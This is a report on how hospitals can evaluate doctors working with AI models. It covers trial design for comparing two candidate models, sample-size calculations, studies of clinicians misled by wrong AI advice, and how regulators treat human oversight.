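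A hospital has to follow these rules whether or not they improve care, but a legal requirement isn't evidence that the doctor makes decisions better. The rules are also changing, as the European certification of Vara's breast screening software shows. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration discussed assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to doctors, Axios reported. Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing, which Whyte addressed in an op-ed that Henry mentions in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

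### Information the model lacks

A doctor may know things that nobody has told the AI. In The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), a doctor named Schwamm points out that a chatbot can work only with the data it receives about a patient.

*The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine* (Chida, 2026) describes a patient with abdominal pain whom Chida saw as a medical student. Chida suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions but also noticed that the patient was looking at the floor, and asked what was worrying her. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer.

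An AI that asked about family history might have learned this too. In the AMIE study, experts gave favourable ratings to 50% of the AI's family histories and only 21% of the doctors'. But a text chat can't show that a patient is looking at the floor. The supervisor's question let them discuss the patient's fears and future cancer screening. A study that scores only diagnoses would miss this benefit, because the question didn't change the likely diagnosis.

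A person's advantage may not last when it comes from information a model could look up. The fact-checkers could search the web, but GPT-4o couldn't. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without web access, the model alone was right 80.4% of the time and the best policy was right 81.1% of the time, so people added 0.7 percentage points. When the model had web access, people added about half as much.

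A hospital should therefore ask what its doctors know that the model doesn't, how often that knowledge changes the decision, and whether the hospital could give it to the model. If a radiologist's advantage comes from reading the patient's history, the hospital could add the history to the model's input. An advantage that comes from examining or talking to the patient is harder to replace.

### Unusual cases

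Medical Economics reports that a few recent studies still found that doctors did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. These cases are a good reason to keep a person involved, provided the system can recognise them. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's uncertainty could be used to identify the cases where people did better. But the model may be confidently wrong about an unusual case, and its uncertainty would not help identify that case.

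Suppose a model is right on 950 of the 1,000 cases where it reports 95% confidence, and 20 of its 50 errors involve patients with a rare condition that it always misses. Its confidence is calibrated, so a policy based only on confidence will automate all 1,000 cases, including those 20. The hospital would do better to send every patient who might have the condition to a doctor, but it first has to discover that the model misses the condition, and there are few records of a rare condition to learn from.

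The doctor also has to stay good at these cases. Medical Economics notes that endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies already show signs of declining skill. Selective automation could make the problem worse, because doctors would get much less practice on ordinary cases, and that practice may be how they learn to recognise unusual ones. If their skills declined, a learning-to-defer system that relied on their old accuracy would send them cases they no longer handle well.

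Doctors disagree about how much this matters. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills doctors need to keep for when the AI is unavailable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, recalls worrying that colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many complications without opening the abdomen.

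A hospital that doesn't want to rely on such progress could give radiologists a random sample of the scans that the model would normally decide alone, without showing them the model's answers. This would keep the radiologists in practice, and an independent expert could check the cases where they disagree with the model for errors it made with high confidence. The model's answer could stand until that review, so the main drawback would be the time needed to read the extra scans.

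## How should two candidate models be compared before use?

A hospital needs to know how its radiologists will decide with the model it buys, whichever cases it leaves to them. The most direct way to find out is to have the radiologists who would use the models try both candidates.

In a basic trial, a hospital randomly assigns radiologists to read scans without AI, with model A or with model B. It also assigns the scans at random, while making sure that every scan is read in all three groups. The hospital records each final decision and how long it took. It also runs both models alone on the same scans, which takes little extra work but which most experiments skip.

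Whoever determines the correct diagnosis shouldn't know which group a reading came from. The group without AI should keep its usual tools, because doctors without a new model rarely work with no help. The two models also need equally neutral descriptions, or the trial will partly measure the effect of the wording, as may have happened with the recruiters.

### What each comparison shows

The choice of which model to buy depends mainly on the difference in final accuracy between the radiologists who used A and those who used B. Since the groups differ only in their model, we can attribute this difference to the model, though the trial doesn't show why it arose. Comparing either group with the radiologists who had no AI shows whether that group's model helps. Comparing either group with its model alone shows whether the radiologists improve on the model. The ranking of the models reverses if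 A is more accurate alone but radiologists are more accurate with B.

To find out why, the hospital can sort the scans by which models were right. The table does this with invented figures for the hypothetical hospital from the start of the report, where model A is right 90% of the time and model B 86%.

| Scans | Share of scans | Radiologists without AI | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 80% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
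| Only A right | 10% | 62% | 84% | 59% |
| Only B right | 6% | 70% | 20% | 95% |
| Both models wrong | 4% | 50% | 20% | 45% |
| All scans | 100% | 82.0% | 84.8% | 89.4% |

In the row where both models are wrong, which covers few scans, radiologists caught 45% of the errors with B and only 20% with A. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, both groups saw the same wrong answer on the same scans, so harder errors can't explain the gap. Either A displayed its wrong answers with more confidence, or its performance on other scans had made radiologists less willing to question it.

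Radiologists without AI were right on 70% of the scans that only A got wrong, so A's extra errors weren't especially hard to spot. A hospital with these results might try changing how A displays its advice before rejecting the model. If unaided radiologists had been right on only 20% of those scans, a better display would have been much less likely to help.

Before the trial starts, the evaluators should decide how much extra time preventing a mistake is worth. Suppose the team with A makes three more mistakes per 100 scans than the team with B but is 30 seconds faster on each scan. Over 1,000 scans, choosing B prevents 30 mistakes and takes a little over eight hours longer, or about 17 minutes per mistake prevented. That is worth the time if the mistakes are missed clots, but may not be if they are typing errors in a report.

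The comparison should also time users' work rather than rely on their own estimates. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

### How many radiologists?

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a difference of three points, between 85% accuracy with one model and 88% with the other. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

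Decisions per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.88, this gives about 2,030 decisions per group. But the formula treats every decision as independent, and 50 decisions by one radiologist tell us less than one decision each by 50 radiologists. The usual correction multiplies the total by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of scans each person reads, and ρ is the share of variation in correctness due to differences between people. A ρ of 0.02 means that radiologists' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If each radiologist reads 50 scans, the number of decisions needed roughly doubles to 4,030 per group, which requires 81 radiologists per group and 243 in all.

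Giving each radiologist more scans helps only to a limited extent. Even if each read thousands, the hospital would still need about 41 per group, because a small group might happen to include the better readers.

Few hospitals have 243 radiologists available for a study. In a smaller study, each person can use both models, on different scans, so that differences in skill mostly cancel out. About 40 radiologists reading 50 scans with each model would be enough to compare A with B, assuming that the difference between the models is about the same for everyone. But experience with one model can change how people treat the next. For example, someone who has just seen A make an absurd mistake may start out suspicious of B.

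The fact-checking experiment randomized the order of its five policies to address this. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned in advance to compare policies within and across participants. The comparison across participants uses only the first policy each person encountered, before any other could influence them. It is much less precise, but a large conflict between the two results would be a warning sign.

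The trial also needs enough different scans. The invented models disagree on 16% of scans, so if every radiologist read the same 50, the choice between A and B would depend on about eight scans. The hospital would need nearly 800 scans just to have the same 80% chance of showing that A is more accurate than B on its own.

Three points is also a large difference compared with the effect of having AI, which raised average accuracy by only 0.52 points in the data on 227 radiologists that Martin reanalysed. To detect a difference that small between two models, a trial would need about 50,000 independent decisions per group. A hospital that can't run such a trial can still rule out a large loss, which may be all it needs if one model is much cheaper or faster.

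### Testing people with bad advice

A model that is wrong 2% of the time would make about 41 errors in 2,030 decisions. With so few errors, the share that people catch is uncertain by up to 15 percentage points either way, and a hospital would learn very little about the worst errors. The hospital therefore has to deliberately include some test cases that the model handles badly.

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, did this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

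Everyone saw a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's percentage risk of an emergency, its annotations marking relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers compared performance across cases where the prediction ranged from very accurate to very misleading.

The three researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. If their ratings of the two groups differed by an average of 3 points unaided, a 60% gain would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would close it. A 120% loss would mean that they were slightly more worried about the patients who were fine than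 about the emergencies.

Because the losses were larger than the gains, an AI needs to be right well over half the time to help on average. If every prediction were either very accurate or very misleading, then judging by the figures, between 59% and 69% would have to be accurate for the gains to offset the losses. This range is only a rough guide, because real predictions are often in between and missing an emergency is worse than worrying about a healthy patient.

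Some of the worst results came on cases that the nurses found easy without AI. The algorithm performed poorly on these cases, and its misleading predictions led nurses to rate emergencies as safe. Someone who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have expected them to make up for each other's weaknesses.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data didn't support the prediction. Ohio State University reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Further analysis suggested that participants didn't reliably notice when the AI was wrong, so telling them to be careful might not have helped much.

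Nearly all the participants were students, and the study used one algorithm, so it can't show which of two models a hospital should buy. But a hospital could easily adapt its method. It could pick scans on which each model does well, poorly and somewhere in between, report the results for each kind separately, then weight them by how often that kind occurs in practice. The weighting matters because a model that causes serious harm on one scan in 10,000 could still be the better choice.

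Choosing so many bad cases will probably make people trust the model less than they would in a clinic, because they see it fail on one scan in three instead of one in 50. One solution is to run the main comparison at the normal error rate and add a separate block of difficult cases at the end.

### Why a good test result isn't enough

A trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, shows how much the comparison group matters. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases. Half of the doctors used the software and half used their usual resources. Veeva's registry entry for the trial, *Evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, specifies that reviewers would judge the answers without knowing each doctor's group.

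| | Usual resources | With Prof. Valmed | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 206 seconds | 94 seconds | n/a |

Doctors with the software took less than half as long. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but with about 120 answers in each group, the difference in first-choice accuracy is uncertain by at least 12 points either way, so the software could have made doctors noticeably more or less accurate.

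The doctors in the software group also gave an answer before using the software. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, but the other doctors ended up at 35% using ordinary references. A study without this control group might have reported the 11-point rise as a benefit from AI.

Users' opinions would have been just as misleading. More than 80% of the doctors who used the software said they would use it again, and their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. The researchers also found signs of substantial overreliance in an exploratory analysis.

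This trial was still a laboratory test. All three cases came from published reports of uncommon diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. A doctor in a clinic has to decide which facts to collect, may be interrupted, and has other patients waiting who would benefit from the 112 seconds saved. We can't tell from written cases whether doctors would spend that time on those patients, on more careful thought or on nothing useful.

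A single session also can't show how people's habits change. The radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study rejected far fewer positive flags in their second year with the software than in their first, so a one-day test at a hospital would have shown only how new users respond to the flags.

After a laboratory trial, a hospital could run models A and B on its current scans without showing anyone the output. This would measure each model's accuracy on local patients and show where the two disagree. The hospital could then give A to some randomly chosen teams and B to others for several months. Independent experts would review a random sample of the scans, including ones where the radiologist and the model agreed, because errors they both made would otherwise go unnoticed.

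Each major update requires a new comparison, but no hospital can repeat the full process every time. It could instead retest people on the scans where the old and new versions disagree, plus some where both are wrong, to see whether people have become less likely to catch the remaining errors.

### Cheaper substitutes

Developers often compare many models without users and involve people only later. For example, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models on 40 diseases and also tested how an AI-assisted process affected doctors' accuracy. Screening models this way saves money, but if doctors test only the top scorer, developers can't find out whether the runner-up would have helped them more. Developers can avoid this problem by testing at least two models with doctors, preferably two that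 make different errors.

**Simulated users.** A language model can play the patient or the doctor thousands of times for very little money, but simulated people tend to be better at using AI than real ones. In the medical chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did far better than real people. Real people also showed little preference for the assistant that Suh and colleagues had trained with a role-played user.

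Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for ranking models. If an assistant confuses a cooperative simulated patient, it will probably confuse real patients too, but success with the simulated patient is weak evidence of success with real ones. Before using a simulation to choose between A and B, a developer should check whether it reproduces a known result from real users, such as how often they catch the current model's errors.

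Collab-CXR, the public dataset from the chest X-ray experiment, contains 314,400 usable probability estimates from radiologists for findings that the AI also assessed. A developer who can run two new models on the same 324 patients' X-rays could see which is more accurate where radiologists tend to be wrong, which would indicate how much each model could add. The data wouldn't show how much of that information radiologists would use, because they saw only one AI's predictions, and people may respond differently to a model with other errors or a different display.

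Reusing the data also means accepting the limits of how the researchers collected them. Martin explains that most of the radiologists assessed different patients with and without AI, so their results partly reflect which patients they got. Others saw each patient first without AI and then with it, so any improvement could come from the AI or from looking twice. Only 33 radiologists provided data that avoid both problems.

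A hospital can also use a method from the fact-checking study to predict a new model's team accuracy. The hospital first estimates V(x), how often people are right when the AI gives a probability of x, and then averages V(x) over the probabilities that the new model gives. Agarwal and colleagues note that ordinary records can be enough to estimate V(x) if people saw the AI's probabilities, and that the same method can predict other measurable outcomes, such as effort.

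The predictions for new policies were close, but every policy in that test used the same AI. No experiment has tested the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol yet.

The shortcut also leaves out much of what could cause a reversal. If V(x) curves upwards, as it roughly did for the fact-checkers, the average rises whenever a model spreads its probabilities further from the middle without losing calibration. A model that has all of another's information and more will then always be predicted to produce the better team. The prediction omits any change the new model itself causes in people's trust or care, and any increase in the overlap between its evidence and theirs.

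Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem of overlap with an extreme case. Suppose a person always has the same information as the AI. If the AI's probability is 50%, the person can only guess and is right half the time. Now suppose the AI is always certain, half the time of "true" and half the time of "false", but the display pools these cases and shows 50% for all of them. The person is certain too and gets every case right, even though the displayed probability is the same as before.

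V(x) also requires the advice to be a probability, so it can't be used to predict the effect of model B adding a heat map or discussing the case with the radiologist. It is most useful when B will replace A and the display will stay the same, and least useful when the hospital is choosing between two quite different products.

### What regulators ask for

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not only on the model in isolation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum kept this idea in its own version of the principles in 2025.

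These principles are guidance. They give a regulator a reason to ask how doctors perform with a device, but they don't require every manufacturer to run a randomised trial or to compare its model with a competitor's. Many tools used in hospitals, such as some that write notes or handle administrative work, fall outside the FDA's oversight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so a buyer should check which date applies to its product.

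An override button can satisfy part of Article 14 even if nobody presses it at the right time. The article sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch and doesn't require a comparison with people working unaided. AI Frontiers makes a similar criticism, that Article 14 and the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST call for human oversight without considering how AI changes the overseer's decisions.

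European approval under medical device rules doesn't show whether a model will make doctors more accurate either. Prof. Valmed received its CE mark, which allows it to be sold for medical use, in March 2025. About 18 months later, news came that doctors using it were no more accurate in the trial. A hospital that wants evidence about its own doctors will usually have to ask for it in the contract. It could require the vendor to share results from comparable users, including cases where the model was wrong, and to allow a trial against a rival model before it commits to buying.
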